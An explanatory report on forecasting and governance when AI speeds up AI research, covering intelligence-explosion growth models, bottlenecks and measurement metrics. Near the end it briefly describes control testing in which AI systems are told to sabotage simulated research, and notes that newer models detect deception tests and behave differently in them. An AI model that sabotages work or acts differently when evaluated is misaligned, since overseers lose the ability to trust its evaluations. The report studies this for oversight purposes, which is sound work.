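# Forecasting and Governance When AI Speeds Up Research and Institutions

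## What acceleration does to ordinary forecasting and policy planning

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development work that people used to do, from writing code to choosing experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build the most capable systems, which was not true a year earlier.

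Forecasters and officials both rely on AI progress continuing at roughly its past speed. Forecasters usually extend past rates of progress into the future. Officials usually make a rule based on what they know, watch how it works, and fix it before the next problem arises. Both approaches are sensible while a technology advances at a fairly steady pace, but they can fail when AI helps build its successors, because that may change the speed of progress.

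### From Good's argument to the software loop

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

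The original argument for an intelligence explosion starts from a demanding premise, a machine better than everybody at everything, and doesn't specify whether a round of improvement takes a week or a generation. Today's version starts from a weaker premise, that AI is good at AI research, and is mostly about speed. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

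In this feedback loop, AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces AI systems that are more capable or need less computing power. A company can then run more and better automated researchers on the same computers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a population of digital researchers whose research lets it keep doubling until it meets some other limit.

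Better hardware or better software (algorithms, training data, code and research methods) can drive such a loop. The software loop is faster because a company can use an improved model in its own laboratory almost at once, whereas a better chip has to wait for factories and data centres that take years to build. Older technologies had loops too, as when better chips run better chip-design tools. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ in how much of the work it does in making its successor. They estimate that at full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Whether progress would then speed up or fade depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and on whether shortages of computing power or data, long training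 runs, or tasks that AI cannot do slow it down.

### Weak and strong recursion

People use "recursive self-improvement" to describe different situations. In The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the term means that an AI system designs and develops its successor without human intervention. Other writers use it when people are still involved. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI but speaks only for himself in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposed a useful distinction in November 2026.

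Ball calls it weak recursion when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to make more iron, or railways carried the materials for laying more railways. He considers this normal in the history of technology, and very powerful. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor. As far as he knows, this has never happened, even with humans, since parents do not design their children's brains.

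To tell whether weak or strong recursion is under way, Ball asks who specifies the tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had just found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Ball suspects that human researchers mostly specified those tasks, under objectives that managers had set, so he sees ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, which fits Ball's reading.

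*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) divides AI research work into execution, review and decision-making. According to the paper, companies have handed nearly all the execution to AI agents, and people look at only a tiny fraction of what the agents do. People still set the broad direction and make the large go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Ball wants people to remain in control in fact as well as in name. A manager who approves a training run based on an AI summary of work that other AI systems have checked is in control in name, but it is hard to say how much real control they have.

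Even weak recursion can cause trouble for planners. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report partly for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Ball thinks weak recursion could make capabilities grow faster over the next year or so than they ever have. Who directs the research matters mainly for control, since forecasts can go wrong whoever directs it.

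### How to state a speed

Acceleration can be measured by the pace multiple, which is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. According to The Indian Express, METR's study found that scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, though the true multiple could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 2.8 (the 95% confidence interval). This figure is hard to interpret without the baseline period and the measure of progress used. If the multiple stays at 2, progress is faster but steady, and forecasters can adjust by redrawing the trend line, but a multiple that keeps rising makes forecasting difficult.

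One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR devised it because models eventually master ordinary benchmarks, and scores on the harder tests that replace them can't be compared with the old scores. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR pooled tasks ranging from a second to a full working day, graded by how long each takes a human expert. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take the expert an hour, though the model itself may need five minutes.

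Understanding AI points out that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, solved some of the hardest tasks METR uses to measure AI ability, so METR could hardly put an upper bound on the model's ability or tell whether an apparent acceleration was real. The measure also leaves out much human work, because the tasks are self-contained and easy to check.

A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, which is another way to keep measuring progress after individual tests stop being useful. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own version of it. A point on such an index has no everyday meaning, unlike a minute of expert time, so forecasters use the slope, which is how fast scores rise over time.

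### The planning cycle and its assumptions

Ordinary planning repeats a cycle of observing, forecasting, deciding, implementing and correcting. Each step relies on an assumption about speed, which planners seldom write down because it is usually true.

People who rely on observation assume that the information is still roughly right when it reaches them. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks and had to cover models whose training finished between July and October 2026, none of which the company had released. An analyst with access only to public products would have been studying an earlier generation.

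Forecasting assumes that the past rate of progress is a guide to the future rate. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the present pace. If the pace doubles tomorrow and stays there, the milestone arrives in two years. If the pace keeps rising after that, the milestone arrives even sooner, and forecasters cannot tell from the old trend line how much sooner.

When policymakers begin a debate, they assume that the options before them will still be the relevant ones at the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Implementation adds its own delay, and an agency that hires staff to supervise a technology assumes that it will still be similar when they start work.

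The process depends most on correction, because correction is supposed to make up for mistakes in the other four steps. This assumes that errors come to light before they do irreparable harm, and that problems arrive far enough apart for officials to deal with one before the next. Until officials make the correction, the old rule stays in force. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that static regulation assumes a rule remains valid until somebody formally revises it, and rejects that assumption for fast-changing systems.

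Faster progress makes laws arrive further behind events, even if legislatures take no longer to pass them. Suppose a law takes three years from the first evidence of a problem to its entry into force. At the old pace, it arrives three years of progress late. If progress is twice as fast, the same three years contain six years of progress at the old pace, and if it is ten times as fast, they contain thirty.

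### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate this arithmetic by imagining that all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 had come in the ten years after 1925, with political upheavals accelerating to match. In this scenario, people land on the moon in 1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within twenty-four hours would have led them to take a quite different and much riskier course.

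MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case on the fact that technology can speed up a great deal, while human thinking, learning and negotiation can speed up only a little. If every process in history sped up equally, the same events would simply happen faster. To show the effect of the uneven speedup, they offer a second version of their thought experiment, in which technology changes as much as it did over the real century but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

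Institutional calendars are even harder to speed up. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce an advisory committee meeting at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this may be why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The notice period protects openness and was not meant to slow decisions down. But if developments came ten times faster, 150 days' worth of them would occur during a 15-day notice period.

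MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help officials significantly, but expect human brains and fixed schedules to remain the limit. How much AI helps officials keep up also depends on the field. Chan and colleagues note that in largely digital domains such as cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI and keep level. In biology, defence may fall behind. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

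The paper presents the compressed decade as an illustration and does not claim that faster progress would be worse than slower progress. It does argue that something like the compressed decade is likely, because AI research effort is growing enormously faster than human research effort. A planner who doubts that forecast can still use the asymmetry, which holds whether progress speeds up by a factor of 2 or 10.

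### Not seeing in time and not correcting in time

An institution can fall behind because it notices a development too late, or because it notices in time but cannot change its rules quickly enough.

Observability is how well and how soon people outside a developer can see what its AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. At present it depends heavily on developers' goodwill. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies disclose this information voluntarily and sporadically, and that each uses its own measures. Companies also use their newest systems internally first. When METR's study was published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the laboratories (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic had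 invited the study and redacted much of the published version.

Poor observability also undermines good forecasting practice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that forecasters tie their forecasts to concrete triggers and, for instance, revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. This advice works only if someone outside the AI companies can tell when that threshold has been passed.

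Adjustable governance means making a rule on present knowledge and correcting it as evidence arrives. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) defends this approach, which it calls adaptive governance, because waiting for definitive proof of every risk would mean acting too late. But the approach can fail even when the relevant facts are widely known. For example, some rules use the amount of computing power spent on training a model to decide whether it carries extra duties. Developers then found that they could also improve a model's performance by spending more computing power when it answers a question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that this may weaken any rule that counts only the computing power used in training.

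Careful drafting can reduce the need to correct a law later. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes the European Union's AI Act as aiming to be "future-proof", chiefly by regulating the uses and effects of technology rather than particular techniques. This helps the law cover products nobody foresaw, but it helps less with numerical limits, which must apply to a specific quantity.

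Learning about developments late and responding to them slowly are separate failures that need different repairs. A legislature that takes three years to amend a law will still respond late, even with excellent reporting. An agency that can rewrite its rules overnight gains little if it learns of each development a year late.

### The Collingridge dilemma at higher speed

An older problem underlies both failures. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980, drawing on cases such as nuclear power and the motor car. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then firms, workers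 and customers depend on the technology and will defend it.

Writers often mention Collingridge's dilemma together with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, treats them as in a sense the same thing, while *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes the pacing problem as compounding the dilemma. The second view is more useful here because it keeps the two problems separate. In Collingridge's dilemma, people learn about a technology's effects after they have come to depend on it, which would be a problem even for a legislature that acted quickly. The pacing problem arises because law changes more slowly than technology.

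Acceleration makes both sides of the dilemma worse. Learning about a system's social effects takes calendar time, because people have to use it, change their habits around it and sometimes come to harm. If developers replace each generation of models before that has happened, officials are always learning about the previous one. Control also becomes harder sooner. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a research process runs only as fast as its slowest stage. Once AI does most of the work, the remaining human steps therefore limit its speed. Handing over each further step then brings a bigger gain in speed than the last, so keeping people involved means giving up more speed. Chan and colleagues warn that people who no longer do the research may also lose the expertise they would need to find its faults.

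The historical record is less bleak than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that industrial countries did clean up their cars, though only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Regulators could manage because they understood how pollution does damage, even when the engines were new. In civil aviation and nuclear power, where failures are rare and hard to calculate, engineers built layers of precaution into equipment, procedures and training. But by the article's standard, letting rules lag and then catch up succeeds only where harm is neither sudden nor irreversible. The article also lists diffuse, weakly defined capabilities among the hardest risks to manage, which is a fair description of general-purpose AI.

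Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the remedies. They include favouring technologies whose mistakes people can correct, keeping several technical options available so that nobody depends on one, and managing entrenchment. These remedies do not require an accurate prediction of what the technology will do, which is a large advantage when forecasts are poor. But somebody must create the alternatives before people depend on the technology, and acceleration shortens the time available for that too.

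## Modelling the feedback from AI to AI research

How much acceleration shortens the time available depends on how much AI speeds up its own development by helping with research. Most attempts to model this effect start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how an economy's researchers produce new ideas. Combined with a few assumptions about automation, the equation shows under what conditions progress would keep accelerating or fade.

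### The growth model

Let A stand for the level of AI software, which rises when developers need less computing power, or compute, to get the same result. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did, A has tripled. Let L stand for research labour and g for the growth rate of A. The model is then:

g = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

The constant θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ describes how much software growth speeds up when more researchers work at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make software grow twice as fast, and at lower values they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is positive, growth slows as software improves unless the company keeps adding researchers.

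Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company buys no more computers. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers on the same machines, so L is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation makes g proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement in software now raises growth by adding researchers (through λ) and lowers it by using up ideas (through β). Progress accelerates if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1, fades if they are below 1, and continues at a constant rate if they equal 1.

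L is exactly proportional to A only if better software makes models cheaper to run. If it makes them cheaper to train, a company uses the savings to train a smarter model, and Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the workforce. They admit that this assumption is questionable.

The timing follows from the same equation. Since g is proportional to A^(λ−β), it grows (λ−β) times as fast as A, and A grows at rate g. Therefore:

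dg/dt = (λ − β) · g²

If g0 is the pace at the moment of full automation, the pace reaches k times g0 after a time of:

t = (1 − 1/k) / ((λ − β) · g0)

So r determines the direction, but the timing depends on the difference between λ and β and on the starting pace. The table uses λ = 1 and a starting pace at which software efficiency triples every year, so g0 is about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3).

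| r | β | Change in pace | Time taken | Software gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | Halves | 3.6 years | 16-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | Rises tenfold | 4.9 years | Millionfold |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | Rises tenfold | 1.7 years | About 130-fold |

At r = 0.8, software still improves 16-fold in 3.6 years, compared with about 55-fold if the pace had held. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency raises the pace by only 12%, so a tenfold rise in pace needs about twenty doublings, or a millionfold gain in efficiency. Nobody knows whether software can improve that much. If it can't, the pace will never rise tenfold.

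The formula also covers only software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a simulation by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes that about half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more compute. If software then progressed ten times as fast and compute kept growing as before, overall AI progress would be about five and a half times as fast.

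### Why the formula's endpoint is not a prediction

When r is above 1, the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. In the worked cases, it does so after 5.5 years at r = 1.2 and after 1.9 years at r = 1.9. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will actually happen. He compares the formula with exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well even though the process later levels off. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits.

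The model also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish and because some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Ord adds that the infinite endpoint partly comes from the choice of equation. If the growth rate of A rose only with the logarithm of A, progress would still grow faster than any exponential but would never reach infinity on a particular date. The formula is therefore most useful while the pace of progress is only a few times its starting value, and least useful close to the endpoint. (Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, so his r matches the one here only at the value 1.)

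### Diminishing returns and the estimates of r

Chan and colleagues begin their case with the size of the automated workforce. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). A model uses about half a million tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. That makes the computers' output equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes AI systems that match experts and cost about as much to run as today's.

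A workforce of that size would greatly speed up progress, but whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on r. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They compared the rate of software progress in each field with the growth in published papers, their stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide. The widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71, and only the one for language models, from 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

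Chan and colleagues use these results to estimate how quickly progress would speed up after full automation. They average the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast, so progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The estimate is conditional on r staying at this level and no other bottleneck appearing.

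This is much faster than the worked cases above would suggest. Their exponents imply an r of about 1.4, and with λ = 1 and a threefold yearly gain, the formula takes 2.9 years to reach a tenfold pace at that r. Two assumptions account for the difference:

- A doubling every 4.5 months is more than a sixfold gain a year, which shortens the time to about 1.7 years.
- Raising λ from 1 to 1.40 shortens it again, to about 15 months. (Chan and colleagues get 17 because they add up whole doublings.)

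The second assumption is hard to defend. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher would have to become more productive as others joined. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either exponent alone. Even if it is, the ratio only shows whether progress accelerates. The date depends on the difference between the exponents, so the "1.5 years" is less well supported than the finding that r may exceed 1.

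The estimates of r could be wrong in either direction. Compute grew rapidly during the years they cover, and some software advances help mainly in very large models, so part of the apparent return to research may be a return to compute, in which case the true r would be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these would raise r. Counting papers also misses ideas borrowed from other fields.

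Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, which doesn't rely on papers. If software progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They used OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute to measure effort, giving compute about two thirds of the weight. Their inputs imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reaches a similarly inconclusive result from evidence on software research in general, where returns may be high enough for growth to accelerate.

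### Compute for experiments

Automated researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill show that if compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, adding 1% more labour without more compute raises research effort by only a third of a percent. Their estimates of r then fall by a factor of three, from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 to roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and progress fades instead of accelerating.

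That adjustment assumes a fixed trade-off between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the trade-off at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how far the companies shifted from people towards compute as compute became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. Economists summarise this response with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits research output.

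Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. When they counted raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means researchers could largely make up for a lack of compute. An explosion would then need only r above 1. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its best ones, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that case, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

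They had only 27 observations, and for lack of better data they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This evidence can't show which of the two versions is right. That depends on whether small experiments show what will work in very large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and that better research might improve such extrapolation. But low-compute experiments may reveal little about what works at larger scales.

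Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* responds to the compute objection by arguing that more efficient algorithms have historically reduced the compute each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same machines. But this only works if the experiments can stay the same size. More efficient algorithms also let the company train a more capable frontier model, and if useful experiments have to keep pace with that model, the company can run no more of them than before.

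AI could greatly speed up software progress even if compute is scarce. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought considers a standard economic formula in which labour and compute are moderately complementary. Under this formula, unlimited superintelligent labour with today's compute would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. Economists might call that limit a bottleneck, but it would make little practical difference to a government facing progress that fast.

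### Data

Developers have relied heavily on internet text to train models, and Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 its supply is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress. Human demonstrations may also become less useful once models surpass the people giving them. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly reduced their reliance on human data by letting models make their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research because an agent can quickly test whether a change makes training more efficient. It suits biology less well because many answers require slow and expensive experiments.

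The severity of the problem also depends on how much past software progress came from improvements in data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite the researcher Beren Millidge's view that most of it did. They think that filtering out poor text gives a one-time gain, but that AI systems might help produce new training tasks for a long time. If so, data could become part of the feedback loop.

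Uneven access to data could also make an acceleration narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help improve algorithms from the broader abilities that raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only the first group to improve. AI could therefore become extremely good at optimisation, programming and parts of mathematics while progress in messier work remained slow.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

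The worked cases assume full automation, but some research tasks may remain unautomated for years. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute used to train a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of unevenness to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the unimproved process accounts for most of the compute.

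*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research without assuming full automation. In the model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. AI research needs every task, so the tasks left to people limit total output. With the complementarity Tadepalli assumes between tasks, automating half of them could raise research capacity at most sixfold, even with unlimited compute for running AI. Automating 90% would raise that limit to about 370-fold.

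An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. More copies of a weak model cannot do tasks beyond its ability, and a more capable model that takes as much compute to run spreads the same compute over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the return on each separately, at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns have to exceed 1, which happens in 49% of his simulations.

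This suggests that hard-to-automate tasks are a weaker objection than they first appear, because the length of tasks AI can do has been growing very quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a supporting theoretical result, in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research produces explosive growth despite bottlenecks. But Tadepalli estimates capability from how quickly METR's time horizon has lengthened. He also has to assume that the difficulty of research tasks follows a particular statistical pattern, and nobody has good data on which tasks will remain with people.

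### Long training runs

A company has to finish training a model before the model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that progress cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time is fixed, progress stays finite at any given date, even if the improvement from one model to the next grows without limit.

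Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If software improves threefold a year, it improves by about a third during a three-month run. At ten times that pace, it would improve almost 16-fold, and the model would be badly out of date before training ended. So a tenfold pace probably requires shorter runs or progress that doesn't depend on new ones. More efficient methods can reach a given capability with less training, and companies can improve an existing model after its initial training. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much either approach can help.

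Slow training doesn't necessarily make the process easier to manage. If research speeds up and training does not, each new model is a larger jump from the last. Ord warns that larger jumps give society less opportunity to learn from systems of intermediate ability.

### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

All the cases so far concern what would happen after automation, fully or nearly. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, looked for a test that works while people still do part of the research. They ask whether AI has reached self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI systems can keep speeding up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

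1. The return to research, meaning how much software efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1%. In the notation above, this is r.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency rises.

In the simple model, after full automation with fixed compute, the second and third quantities multiply to 1, so the condition becomes r > 1 again. Before full automation, the second quantity is usually the hardest to measure because it depends on how much a better model helps a working researcher.

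For the first quantity, Cunningham and colleagues divide a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency by roughly threefold yearly growth in research effort, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where one point separates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from Opus 4.8. They take the third quantity from past models, whose scores rise by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7. If better software has the same effect as more compute, as they assume, each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

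They then estimate how much each point has raised productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. To reach it, AI would have needed to make research nearly twelve times as productive over those 16 points.

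The true figure is probably below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the staff overestimated their gains. Research also depends on compute, so speeding up people's work raises total research effort by less. But an average over many models can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues believe each point has become more valuable, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. In a research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Chan and colleagues read the same result as a sign that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

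### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics doubt that AI is becoming the kind of researcher the feedback loop requires. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert argues that AI is improving at many tasks at once rather than becoming superhuman at narrow ones. He expects models to become reliable at things they now do only occasionally, while software development largely keeps its existing constraints. In the growth model, an ordinary AI researcher would also enlarge the workforce if it became cheap enough, so the model does not require a superhuman one. But if the remaining constraints are compute or unusually good judgement, adding ordinary researchers would help much less.

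A related objection is that AI finds only the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can quickly clear the fruit within its reach, but more hours of picking then add little.

METR's researchers tested this on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each further one-percent speed-up. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version to improve and up to $10,000 to spend on compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after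 a few thousand dollars, while spending on people kept producing results.

This is some of the best direct evidence against a strong feedback loop, although it comes from one task where people had already found many of the easier improvements. It also measures only how much further a given model gets with more spending. A feedback loop depends on the next model too, which may find improvements that the current one can't. Repeating the test with each generation would show whether the plateau is rising, and how fast.

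Sceptics also argue that money and politics may slow the rapid growth in compute that accompanied past software progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A slowdown in compute would be more serious in light of research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which finds that software advances have mostly benefited large training runs. If that pattern is unavoidable, better algorithms will soon be of little use without more compute. But researchers may have discovered methods that suit large runs because their employers were paying for large runs. In that case, automated researchers with a fixed supply of compute could look for methods that suit smaller runs.

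The most general objection is that nobody has tested the model under anything like these conditions. Ho and Whitfill note that Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would increase that number by orders of magnitude within a few years. This is a good reason to distrust any date the formula produces, and also any calculation showing that progress will fade, since it uses the same equation. Whitfill and Cunningham reviewed the possible bottlenecks, found none of the evidence overwhelming, and concluded that they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

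### What a planner has to estimate

The growth rate of software efficiency matters most, because it sets the starting pace and enters the estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If the true figure were tenfold and research effort were still growing threefold, each point on the capabilities index would have to raise research effort by only about 7%. The observed 9% would then be enough to reverse their conclusion. Tadepalli's model is also sensitive to this rate. Learning it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Explosions occur in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

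His ranking leaves out experiment compute, however, because the compute in his model only runs automated researchers. The 49% probability therefore doesn't account for every friction. Whether researchers can learn from small experiments should rank alongside the efficiency rate, since the answer can move r from well above 1 to well below it. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper substitute of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

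The next input is how much research effort each gain in AI capability adds. Staff surveys give only a rough estimate, and planners should watch whether the figure rises from one model to the next. Companies could help by publishing how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

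The remaining inputs affect the timing more than the direction. λ needs its own estimate, because two forecasts with the same r can differ by years. The length of a training run limits how soon a new model can contribute, and the room left for software to improve limits how long the acceleration can last. A planner can try a range of values for these inputs and see which change the decision. If a law takes three years to prepare, a planner needs different plans for a tenfold pace after 1.7 years and one after 4.9 years, even though r is above 1 in both cases.

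## Measuring how far AI is speeding up AI research

Analysts estimate how much AI speeds up its own development by collecting indirect signs and checking whether they are consistent. The ideal test would compare two otherwise identical companies, one of which did its research without AI, but no such pair exists.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The metrics cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still supervise the work. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap because AI agents produce more code and decisions than people have time to review. It can also narrow the gap because agents leave detailed logs and can help with the reviewing.

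### What each kind of metric can show

Experiments test AI systems under controlled conditions. The most familiar experiments are benchmarks of research tasks, such as reproducing a published paper. They give early warning of what AI could do, but most cover only software engineering. Real research has vaguer goals and takes longer, so a high score doesn't show how far away automation is. A more expensive experiment gives the same tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to mixed teams. If the mixed teams do best, people still add something, but it may not be useful supervision, since the people and the AI may have just divided the tasks between them.

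Two other experiments concern control of AI systems. Testers can instruct an AI system to sabotage a simulated research project and count how often the company's safeguards catch the sabotage, but this doesn't show whether the system would try sabotage unprompted. They can also test for deceptive or disobedient behaviour, but the newest models increasingly detect such tests and behave differently in them.

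Compute efficiency corresponds to the A of the growth model, but it can rise without any new discovery. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 training operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A company could therefore appear to have improved its methods when it had only trained larger models. Efficiency also doesn't measure the best achievable score, which might stay at 75% while the compute needed to score 50% falls every year.

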